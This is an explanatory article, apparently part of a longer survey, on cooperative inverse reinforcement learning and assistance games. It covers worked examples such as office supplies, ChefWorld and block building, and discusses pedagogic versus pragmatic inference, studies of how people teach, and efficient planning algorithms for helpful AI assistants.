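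As with the morning coffee, helping is different from copying. When the baker reaches for the cherries, a good sous-chef keeps working on the dough. *AssistanceZero* (2025) criticises code autocomplete tools on these grounds, because they predict or replace the user's actions instead of complementing them.

Shah distinguishes what a system does from how its developers trained it. Human feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two attempts, could produce a system that behaves like either a reward learner or an assistant. The pie argument concerns which behaviour developers should aim for and does not rule out any training method.

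Shah credited the models to earlier work by Fern and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and described the 2020 paper as explaining why they are attractive. The paper's version follows the older model in treating the person as part of the environment. The sous-chef can therefore take advantage of a baker's habit of setting out cherries, but the model does not explain why the baker would adopt that habit.

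The argument's main limit, which Shah acknowledged, is that it assumes the machine is optimal. The paper examines mathematically whether optimal behaviour would be what people want, but doesn't consider how to produce it. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward the person might have and update all of them each time she acts. This is trivial with three pies, but thirty independent yes-or-no preferences produce more than a billion combinations, and Shah called exact updating over so large a set intractable.

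When he was interviewed, he worked at DeepMind and did not plan to continue the technical research himself. He thought others could usefully look for algorithms to solve the problem directly, but that he could achieve more by arguing more generally that AI systems should combine learning what people want with acting on it.

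## How it differs from standard inverse reinforcement learning

The learner in standard IRL, like the reward learner in Shah's comparison, finishes learning before it starts work. This timing is only one of the ways IRL differs from a CIRL game.

| | Standard IRL | CIRL game |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reward the machine pursues | Left open; a naive learner adopts the inferred reward as its own | The principal's |
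| Whether the person takes the watcher into account | No | Yes, when doing so raises the shared reward |
| What the machine can do while it learns | Watch | Watch, work and ask |
| When learning ends | Before the machine acts | It can go on for as long as the game lasts |

The designer can easily settle whose reward the machine should pursue by giving it the fixed aim of serving the person.

IRL's assumptions about the person are harder to change, because the inference depends on them. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, assume that her policy does not change in response to what she has already done or seen. This lets them treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities. It also means that a woman who sees her assistant reach for the wrong cupboard is assumed to carry on as before. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people who knew a new robot toy was watching them would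 probably behave differently. He added that under IRL a person cannot describe her goals in words and can only show the machine how she would like it to talk.

Some researchers have let the machine act while it learns and kept the name IRL. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a maze in which a person walks to a target that only she knows and the machine unlocks doors for her. Before each attempt the machine commits to a policy, which she can see, so in effect it chooses the layout of the maze. Each layout gives her different choices, much as tampering with the coffee grinder would, so the machine can learn more about the target by changing the layout and observing her route. In the paper's experiments, the machine estimated the reward much better than it could in the standard setting. But the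 person picks the best route through the current maze without considering what the machine will learn from it.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also drop the shared reward. In one of their examples, a car meets a pedestrian at a junction. The car has to work out what the pedestrian wants and give way, but it also has its own destination. They still describe the usual IRL learner as a passive observer that cannot learn during an interaction.

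In CIRL, the person may choose an action partly to teach the machine. This distinguishes CIRL more than the machine's ability to learn while it works, which other methods also allow.

### Standard IRL as a best response

Standard IRL still fits inside the CIRL framework. Suppose the principal always gives expert demonstrations, doing whatever is best for the task itself. The assistant can then treat θ as a hidden fact about the world and her actions as evidence about it. If the assistant can only watch at first, its best response (the policy that earns the most when hers is held fixed) is to form a belief about θ from her actions, which is IRL, and then act on that belief.

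Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive different IRL methods from different assumptions about the principal's fixed policy. An assistant that expects a perfect expert can draw its conclusions from Ng and Russell's inequalities, while the exponential rule suits one that expects the expert to make mistakes.

To study these cases, the 2016 paper defines an apprenticeship game, a turn-based CIRL game with two phases. The principal and the assistant take turns acting in the learning phase, and the assistant acts alone in the deployment phase. The paper's results about teaching come from these games, so they do not directly cover a kitchen where the two work side by side. Kleine Büning and colleagues distinguish their own setting from the paper's on this basis.

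During deployment the assistant receives no more evidence. Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper states that it should then act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the average reward, which has a short proof. For any fixed policy π, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states. The weight w(s) of a state is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. Averaging over the belief gives

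E[ Σ w(s) R(s; θ) ] = Σ w(s) E[ R(s; θ) ],

because the weights depend on the policy and not on θ. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the one that is best for the average reward. The assistant can solve one ordinary planning problem instead of one for each θ.

Strictly, this argument applies to the average of the rewards, not the average of θ. The two give the same result if the reward is linear in θ, as it is in the 2016 paper's office-supply example and grid experiments. But suppose θ is the number of sugars the principal takes in her coffee, either none or four with equal probability, and any number but the right one ruins it. The mean of θ is two sugars, which is certain to be wrong, while the average reward is higher for none or four.

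The theorem also stops applying once more evidence is available, for example when a sous-chef can still ask the baker which pie she wants.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that an expert may not be the best teacher. The principal needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

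In the learning phase, the principal can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. In the deployment phase, the assistant can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, so it makes more items in total if it splits its effort.

An expert ignores the assistant and gets as much as she can from her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. She therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She makes one of each only at 0.5, where all three options tie.

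An assistant that sees an expert make two staples learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its mean estimate of θ is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees the expert make two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

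A principal who knows this can count the assistant's output along with her own.

| She makes | The assistant makes | Together | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is as good as making two staples when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. It is as good as making two paperclips when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, she should make one of each.

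Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in the learning phase, but the assistant makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat this tension between informative and immediately useful actions as central to assistance games.

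The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response to her teaching. If it knows that she is teaching and she makes one of each, it can infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean that is still 0.5. If she makes two staples, the mean is now 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the best response. An assistant that still assumed she was an expert would wrongly infer that θ was exactly 0.5 when she made one of each, but it would make the right supplies.

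Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and her assistant earn 69, and teaching raises this only slightly, to 69.27. They would earn 69.28 if the assistant knew θ from the start, so teaching recovers almost all of what they lose through the assistant's ignorance. That loss is small because the principal's choice changes for only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ.

### What Theorem 3 proves

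Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper states that in some apprenticeship games the principal's best response to an IRL assistant is not an expert demonstration. If πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, then in these games

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The office supplies example is enough to prove this, but expert demonstrations can still be enough in other cases. If the assistant could make only 90 staples or 90 paperclips, it would need to know only whether θ was above or below 0.5, and an expert could show it that without losing any reward. The theorem also doesn't imply that the assistant should abandon IRL, since the teaching principal does better with an assistant that runs it.

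A NeurIPS reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether the result depends on the two players having different abilities. It does in the office-supply game, because an assistant limited to the principal's own three options could always be right by copying an expert.

A difference in circumstances can have the same effect, even when the principal and the assistant have the same abilities. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the principal, tea 0.6 and cocoa nothing, and the assistant knows none of this. It watches her choose one drink, then serves her one drink a day for a week in a cottage without coffee. If she chooses coffee, the assistant must guess between tea and cocoa, so the expected total is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. If she chooses tea, an IRL assistant concludes that tea is her favourite and serves it all week, for a total of 0.6 + 7 × 0.6 = 4.8, so she should choose tea.

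Expert demonstration has an advantage that Theorem 3 leaves out. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described pairing an expert with an IRL learner as very robust, because it relies only on people doing something like what they want. Their mistakes can be related to how bad the consequences are, which in theory limits the damage. He contrasted this with a person in a maze where every move carries the same penalty, who could ignore the maze and use left and right turns to spell out her rewards in binary. That would convey far more if the machine used the same code. The office-supply principal stays much closer to expert behaviour, never giving up more than 0.11 of her own reward to teach.

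Two policies can also be best responses to each other and still do poorly together. Suppose the players settle on the opposite convention, in which the assistant responds to two staples by making 90 paperclips and to two paperclips by making 90 staples. Neither player can gain by changing alone, but their average total is 68.28, less than an expert and an IRL assistant earn. Hadfield-Menell proves in his dissertation, with a different example, that such pairs exist.

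### Teaching on a grid

The office-supply game is small enough for an analyst to check every policy. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximate teaching rule. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the assistant looks for a θ that would explain the feature totals it has observed. The principal works out which totals the assistant would expect from someone with her θ, and then chooses a path τ that comes close to them:

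τ = argmax [ φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ].

Here φ(τ) stands for the feature totals of the path, so φ(τ)ᵀθ is the reward she earns along it. The symbol φ_θ stands for the totals the assistant would expect on average. The number η sets how much teaching matters, and at η = 0 the rule produces an expert demonstration.

In the office-supplies example, suppose the principal makes ten pairs of items for an assistant that expects a noisily rational expert with β = 2. If θ is 0.1, the assistant expects about 18 of the 20 items to be staples. If θ is 0.4, it expects about 13. A principal whose θ is 0.4 can therefore signal this by making 13 staples and 7 paperclips, although each paperclip earns her 0.2 less reward than a staple. A perfect expert would make 20 staples in both cases.

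The 2016 experiments used a robot on a grid. The features measured closeness to certain points on the map, and θ was a set of weights between −1 and 1, one for each point. In the first half of the game, a simulated principal steered the robot from the middle of the map while the assistant watched. The assistant then took control, starting from a random square. It learned by maximum entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi routes.

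In one illustration, the expert goes straight to the area of highest reward and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where that area is. The teaching principal visits both areas of high reward, so the assistant estimates the reward map much more accurately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn rewards, with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the value the assistant loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. They also measured the distance between the estimated and true weights, and the KL divergence, which here measures how much the behaviour implied by the estimated weights differs from that implied by the true weights. The dissertation gives the averages, and lower is better on all three measures.

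| Measure | 3 features: expert | 3 features: teaching | 10 features: expert | 10 features: teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching reduced regret by 98 per cent with 3 features and by 73 per cent with 10. With 10 features, the estimated weights were almost as far from the truth as without teaching, but the assistant acted much better, presumably because it had learned the weights that mattered most for where to go. The principal and the assistant steered the same robot with the same moves, so the benefit of teaching here did not come from a difference in their abilities.

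These figures cover only the assistant's half of the game and leave out the reward the principal gives up while teaching, so they overstate the net gain. Another reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether the gap might arise because the assistant sees only one demonstration. Repeating the demonstration from the same square would add little, since a perfect expert would take the same path again, but expert demonstrations from several squares would probably narrow the gap.

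A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant expected the principal to be. Regret was lowest when the assistant expected moderate noise in her behaviour, even though the simulated principal planned her path carefully. In the office-supply illustration, an assistant that expects random behaviour predicts 10 staples out of 20 whatever θ is, and one that expects perfection predicts 20 for every θ below 0.5. Either way, the assistant cannot learn from her choice whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a related limit on how confident an IRL assistant can become, however rational it assumes the principal to be.

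She also knew θ exactly and understood how the assistant learned, which few real users do. A reviewer complained that the paper had no data from real people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations, but they infer this from the users' incentives. Hadfield-Menell offered Filan anecdotal support, saying he knows people who avoid clicking on something because the recommender system would then show them more of it.

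## Reading actions as messages

The assistant in the office-supply game assumed that the principal was acting as an expert and didn't know she was teaching it. It still made the right supplies, but in other games it would do better if it knew.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of an assistant that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches the principal walk to a place she can reach equally well by either route. Reasoning about her walk can go through four steps.

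1. A literal principal ignores the watcher. If grass is allowed, she picks a route at random. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement.
2. A literal assistant expects her to behave like this. Suppose it starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. She is twice as likely to do that if grass is forbidden, so the assistant raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3.
3. A pedagogic principal acts partly in order to inform. She knows that the pavement would suggest that grass is forbidden, so she always walks on the grass if it is allowed.
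4. A pragmatic assistant interprets her actions as chosen partly in order to inform. If she takes the pavement, it concludes that grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says she ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. Her words would also be true if she had eaten all of it, but a listener infers that some is left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

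### Soup or salad

The reasoning could continue for ever, with the principal anticipating the pragmatic reading, the assistant anticipating that, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid the regress by looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other. Their principal is noisily rational, and the value Q of her action takes into account how it will change the assistant's belief b:

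P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant uses the same probabilities to update its belief:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ).

Q depends on what the assistant will do once it holds the new belief b′, and b′ depends on how probable each action is under Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and look for a solution to both formulas at every step. They assume the principal knows the assistant's belief or can infer it from the assistant's actions.

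The test case, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. Both players can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée and toast. They earn a reward only if they make the dish the principal has in mind, and she cannot tell the assistant directly which one it is.

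In one illustration, the principal wants soup, but the assistant at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal assistant assumes she acts as if the assistant already knew the recipe, and it never works out that she wants soup. A pragmatic assistant reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it changes its mind. She acts the same way with both assistants but gets soup only with the pragmatic one.

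Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start.

| Principal's rationality | Expert principal, literal assistant | Pedagogic principal, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both pairs do badly when the principal's choices are very noisy. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic principal and her pragmatic assistant already do about as well as a perfect expert with a literal assistant. But the pairs differ in both players, so comparing them does not separate the effect of her teaching from that of the assistant's interpretation. The simulated principal also behaved exactly as the pragmatic assistant assumed.

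### A cap on what the assistant can believe

In a 2026 block-building task by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (the first author of the ChefWorld paper), a principal and an assistant build one of two four-block shapes together, and only the principal knows which. The difficulty arises after two moves, when one block stands on top of another. The low shape then needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The principal places the next block and the assistant places the last. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared score, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

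Suppose she places her block at the side. If she wants the low shape, this was her only good move. If she wants the tall shape, a block on top would have been just as good, so a literal assistant expects a tall-shape builder to start at the side only half the time. Let b be the probability that the assistant gave the low shape before her move. Even if it takes her to be perfectly rational, Bayes' rule raises this only to

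b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.2, the new belief is 1/3. Whenever b is below 1/3, the new belief stays below 1/2, so the assistant places the last block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting on top would not help a principal who wants the low shape either, since that move fits only the tall shape, so she cannot get the low shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this kind of cap appears whenever every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another.

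One more round of reasoning removes the cap. A pedagogic principal considers how a literal assistant would respond to each of her moves, and in this model she expects it to make occasional mistakes. If b is 0.2 and the assistant's rationality parameter is 1, she expects the following average scores.

| Her move | Chance that the assistant then adds a side block | Average score if she wants the low shape | Average score if she wants the tall shape |
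|---|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should start at the side if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the tall one. A pragmatic assistant that expects her to follow this rule perfectly takes a block at the side as proof that she wants the low shape, however unlikely that seemed before.

The result depends on the literal assistant sometimes making mistakes. If b is below 1/3, a literal assistant that never made mistakes would complete the tall shape after either move. The principal would then have no reason to prefer one move to the other, and her choice would carry no information. If the mistakes are rare, she has only a slight reason to prefer the informative move, so she must be very rational to choose it reliably. With the numbers in the table and a β of 5 for the principal, a block at the side raises the pragmatic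 assistant's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to 0.71. With a β of 2, the belief rises only to 0.42, which is above the literal cap but too low to change what the assistant builds.

### Where one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal policy pair in games they call action-separable, where no action is best for a pedagogic principal under two different goals. Her informative action must also let the pair earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Under these conditions, her first action reveals the goal without losing any reward, so the pair does as well as a fully informed pair, and no pair can do better.

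Requiring that teaching never reduce the principal's reward is a demanding condition. The examples of the breakfast card, the baker's cherries and the office supplies do not meet it, because in each one the principal may have to give up some reward to inform the assistant.

The theorem also assumes perfectly rational players, and the analysis leaves out odd moves such as placing a block far from the others. In some games, one action is best for several goals, so it narrows down the possibilities without identifying the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these games for future work. They tested the block task in simulation, without human participants.

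### Codes that both sides must share

A pragmatic assistant has to know how the principal chooses her signals, and more than one convention may work, as with the card at breakfast. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. People often settle on the convention that stands out most, called a focal point, which here is to press blue for blue. In the block task, the focal point is what a literal principal would do, and both players work out the meaning of a side block from there.

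Other codes, like the left and right turns in Hadfield-Menell's maze, have no such starting point. In the same interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell discussed a person who types out her entire reward function and leaves the rest to the machine. This can be an optimal way to play a CIRL game, but he called it "an incredibly brittle solution". He said a code replaces the problem of specifying preferences with the problem of specifying how to specify them.

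A pragmatic assistant falls between such codes and the more robust pairing of an expert with an IRL learner. It starts from ordinary behaviour, so a block placed at the side is still some evidence that the principal wants blocks there. But it draws stronger conclusions than ordinary behaviour would justify, and these are reliable only if the principal is teaching.

### A principal who is not teaching

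A literal principal may take the pavement even though grass is allowed. A literal assistant then assigns a probability of 2/3 to the false claim that grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic assistant becomes certain of it.

In the block task, such a mistake can lower the pair's score from 2 to 0. A literal principal who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and a pragmatic assistant then adds another side block. When b is 0.2 and the assistant makes no mistakes of its own, the average scores are as follows.

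| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic principal | 1.6 | 2 |
| Literal principal | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order in every game with a shared reward. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal principal and assistant, H₁ the pedagogic principal, R₁ the pragmatic assistant and U the expected reward. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

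The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant's policy is the best response to a pedagogic principal. The second holds because teaching a literal assistant is at least as good as ignoring it. The third holds because the literal assistant's policy is the best response to a literal principal. So interpreting a literal principal pragmatically is never better than interpreting a pedagogic principal literally.

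This does not settle which assistant to build, because the designer can choose the assistant but not the principal. In the block task with b at 0.2, a pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 if the principal is teaching and loses 0.4 if she is not, so it is better if more than half of principals teach. With b at 0.1, it gains 0.2 or loses 0.7, so nearly four in five principals would have to teach.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of assistant on recordings of real people from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016). Sixty participants moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. Half the participants earned points only for their own moves. The other half knew that a partner would watch them and then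 play on a different grid, and that they would also receive the partner's points.

The participants with partners did teach, taking routes through several safe colours and going back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the participants who were teaching.

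In Milli and Dragan's test, the assistant had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The pragmatic assistant was least accurate with participants who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with participants who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal assistant, though the difference was not statistically significant. It did better than the literal assistant with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its poorer results with human teachers came from differences between the model and real people.

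Part of the explanation may be that some participants did not teach when they were supposed to. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

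Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a better model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The model matched the participants' moves much more closely, but the assistant's guesses did not improve. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better yet be worse at inferring the reason for it.

Their numerical example also works with a woman who wants coffee on three mornings and tea on six. On the coffee mornings she reaches for the grinder twice and the kettle once. On the tea mornings she reaches for the kettle twice and the teapot four times. One observer knows these frequencies exactly. Another is right about the coffee mornings but wrongly believes that she reaches for the kettle on two tea mornings out of three. Both start each morning with even odds on coffee and tea. When she reaches for the kettle, the accurate observer still has even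 odds. The other gives tea a probability of 2/3, which is correct for the kettle mornings, because the mistake about her habits happens to offset the mistake in the starting odds.

### More control for the principal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this criticism that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They add that this reduces the overconfidence found in literal assistants.

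In the block task, the principal does gain control. If b is below 1/3, a literal assistant completes the tall shape whatever she does, while a pragmatic assistant lets her choose the shape with her first block. But she can use this control only if she knows how the assistant will interpret that block. If she wants the tall shape but starts at the side without thinking, she gets the wrong shape because the assistant responds to that block. So the reply is more convincing for a tool she uses every day and can learn to steer than for one she is using for the first time.

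### What people do

Real observers seem to gain more from a demonstrator's teaching than from knowing that she is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, new participants watched the recordings from the coloured grid and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching, but only 1.14 times as high when the experimenters told observers that she was communicating. This favours literal assistants, since they too can benefit from teaching.

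Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, found a similar pattern in a game where the person being helped is the one who lacks information. Sixty participants placed keys on trays so that a user could work out which door each key opened, and 50 others judged the results as users. A model that places keys only for convenience correlated poorly with the first group's choices (0.32), while a model that also considers what the user will infer reached 0.95. For the users' judgments, a literal model based on distance reached 0.91, and a pragmatic one raised this only to 0.95.

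People do not always teach when they have the chance. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired learners with teachers. The learners collected objects whose values depended on shape and colour, and the teachers could see those values. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. The teachers' own points did not count, so they could have used any signal they liked. Most just played as well as they could, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the other rounds.

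The same experiment showed how a code can fail. Some teachers saw the shapes and colours that the learner saw, and others saw only the values. The 164 pairs had these average scores:

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat did not help when the teacher could not see what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see it. Words can still be very useful when the two sides share a vocabulary. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) finds that instructions work best for an assistant that will act only briefly, while descriptions of what the person values work best for one that will act for longer.

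Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them reason more deeply about people. One obstacle is that a teacher may misjudge what the learner has understood, whereas Fisac and colleagues assume she can work it out. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) analysed data from 30 people who taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. They expected teachers to keep choosing cards that resembled the rule and overlook cards that would exclude other rules. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew and told her when she seemed to be wrong. For example, it could say that she seemed to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule might still be about fill. This feedback led teachers to choose significantly more informative cards.

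## Computing good behaviour: from exact planning to trained assistants

The breakfast, bakery and office-supply games are small enough to solve by hand. Larger tasks need a general method for computing what the two players should do, and the amount of computation required depends heavily on how much private information each player has.

### One secret instead of many

Planning for two players with private information is extremely hard in general, even when they want the same thing. Suppose two cooks work in separate rooms, and at each step each tastes a sauce the other cannot taste and finds it good or bad. After ten steps, a cook may have had any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of results, and her policy has to specify a move for every one. If she has two possible moves, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for that step alone. The best one depends on the other cook's rule, which comes from an equally large set.

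Researchers call this kind of problem a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Computing the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the players have much less private information than usual. Both players see the state and each other's actions, so only θ is private, and the principal learns it once, at the start. The baker's θ has three possible values (apple, blueberry or cherry), and that number stays the same however long the game lasts.

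Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a single-actor problem. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Each step then goes as follows.

1. The coordinator gives the assistant an action. It gives the principal a rule that assigns an action to every θ, such as "tick the card if you want tea, and otherwise leave it blank".
2. The principal looks up her own θ in the rule and does what it prescribes.
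3. The coordinator sees her action. It knows which values of θ would have led to that action under the rule, so it can update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator chooses again.

The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, this POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| states, and for any policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The coordinator's best policy therefore yields an optimal policy pair.

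As a corollary, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief about θ and, for the principal, θ itself. The assistant can therefore forget how it arrived at its belief. Under these policies, a sous-chef that gives cherry pie a probability of 0.9 does the same thing whether it formed that belief from one clear hint or several vague ones.

### Planning without listing every rule

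The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but may have a great many choices. At each step it picks one rule for the principal and one action for the assistant, so the number of choices is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

At breakfast the principal has three moves and two possible preferences, so there are 3² = 9 rules that assign a move to each preference. The assistant has three actions, so the coordinator has 9 × 3 = 27 choices. In a bakery with ten pies, where the baker can set out any of ten fruits or carry on with her own work, there are 11¹⁰ rules, or about 26 billion.

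Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a planner does not need to list these rules. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner works out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it, starting at the end of the game and moving backwards. Their modified update begins with a plan for the assistant, which specifies what it does now and how it will respond to anything the principal might do. Given that plan, the principal can work out the value of each of her actions, because she knows θ and sees the whole state. The planner can therefore find her best action for one θ at a time. If b is the belief and Q(a; θ) is the value of her action a under the plan, then

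max_δ Σ b(θ) Q(δ(θ); θ) = Σ b(θ) max_a Q(a; θ),

where δ ranges over all her rules and both sums run over θ. The left side compares 26 billion rules in the large bakery. The right side needs only 10 × 11 = 110 values.

In the breakfast game, for example, the assistant's plan assigns a drink to each state of the card. Four of the eight possible plans are enough to show the pattern. The numbers in brackets are the totals for each kind of principal.

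| If blank | If she ticks coffee | If she ticks tea | Coffee drinker's best move | Tea drinker's best move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Leave blank (1) | Leave blank (0.6) | 0.8 |
| Coffee | Coffee | Tea | Leave blank (1) | Tick tea (0.9) | 0.95 |
| Tea | Coffee | Tea | Tick coffee (0.9) | Leave blank (1) | 0.95 |
| Coffee | Tea | Coffee | Leave blank (1) | Tick coffee (0.9) | 0.95 |

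Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the computation in each backward step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. They measured the reduction in computing time in a cooking game, where the principal and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing at each step. The two earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the recipe the principal wants. The following computing times are for two ingredients.

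| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard method. With three ingredients instead of two, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

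The modified update also improves the approximate planners needed for larger games. In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, a planner that explores possible futures by random simulation earned an average reward of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it, using 30,000 simulations. One of the games Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

A POMDP is still hard to solve after this saving. A plan must include a response to each of the principal's possible actions, so the number of plans grows very quickly as the game gets longer or she gets more options. In the cooking experiments, extra ingredients slowed both exact methods much more than extra recipes did.

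### An optimal pair is not yet an assistant

Six of the eight breakfast plans average 0.95 if the principal follows her part of the plan, so a planner has no basis for choosing the natural ones over the others. In the last row of the table, the assistant brings tea when coffee is ticked. A user who ticked the drink she wanted would always get the other one, for a total of 0.5, which is worse than she would do with an assistant that ignored the card and guessed.

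The coordinator is imaginary, so nobody tells a real user the code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from solving a CIRL game. A real assistant also has to handle coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

In a cooking problem solved by Malik and colleagues, a principal and her assistant can make a sandwich from one unit of meat and two of bread, or a soup from one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In one solution, the assistant starts with the meat. The principal prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Either dish takes at least two steps, which give the pair four moves. A sandwich needs only three, so her pause need not delay it, but the pause helps only if the assistant understands that it means she wants a sandwich.

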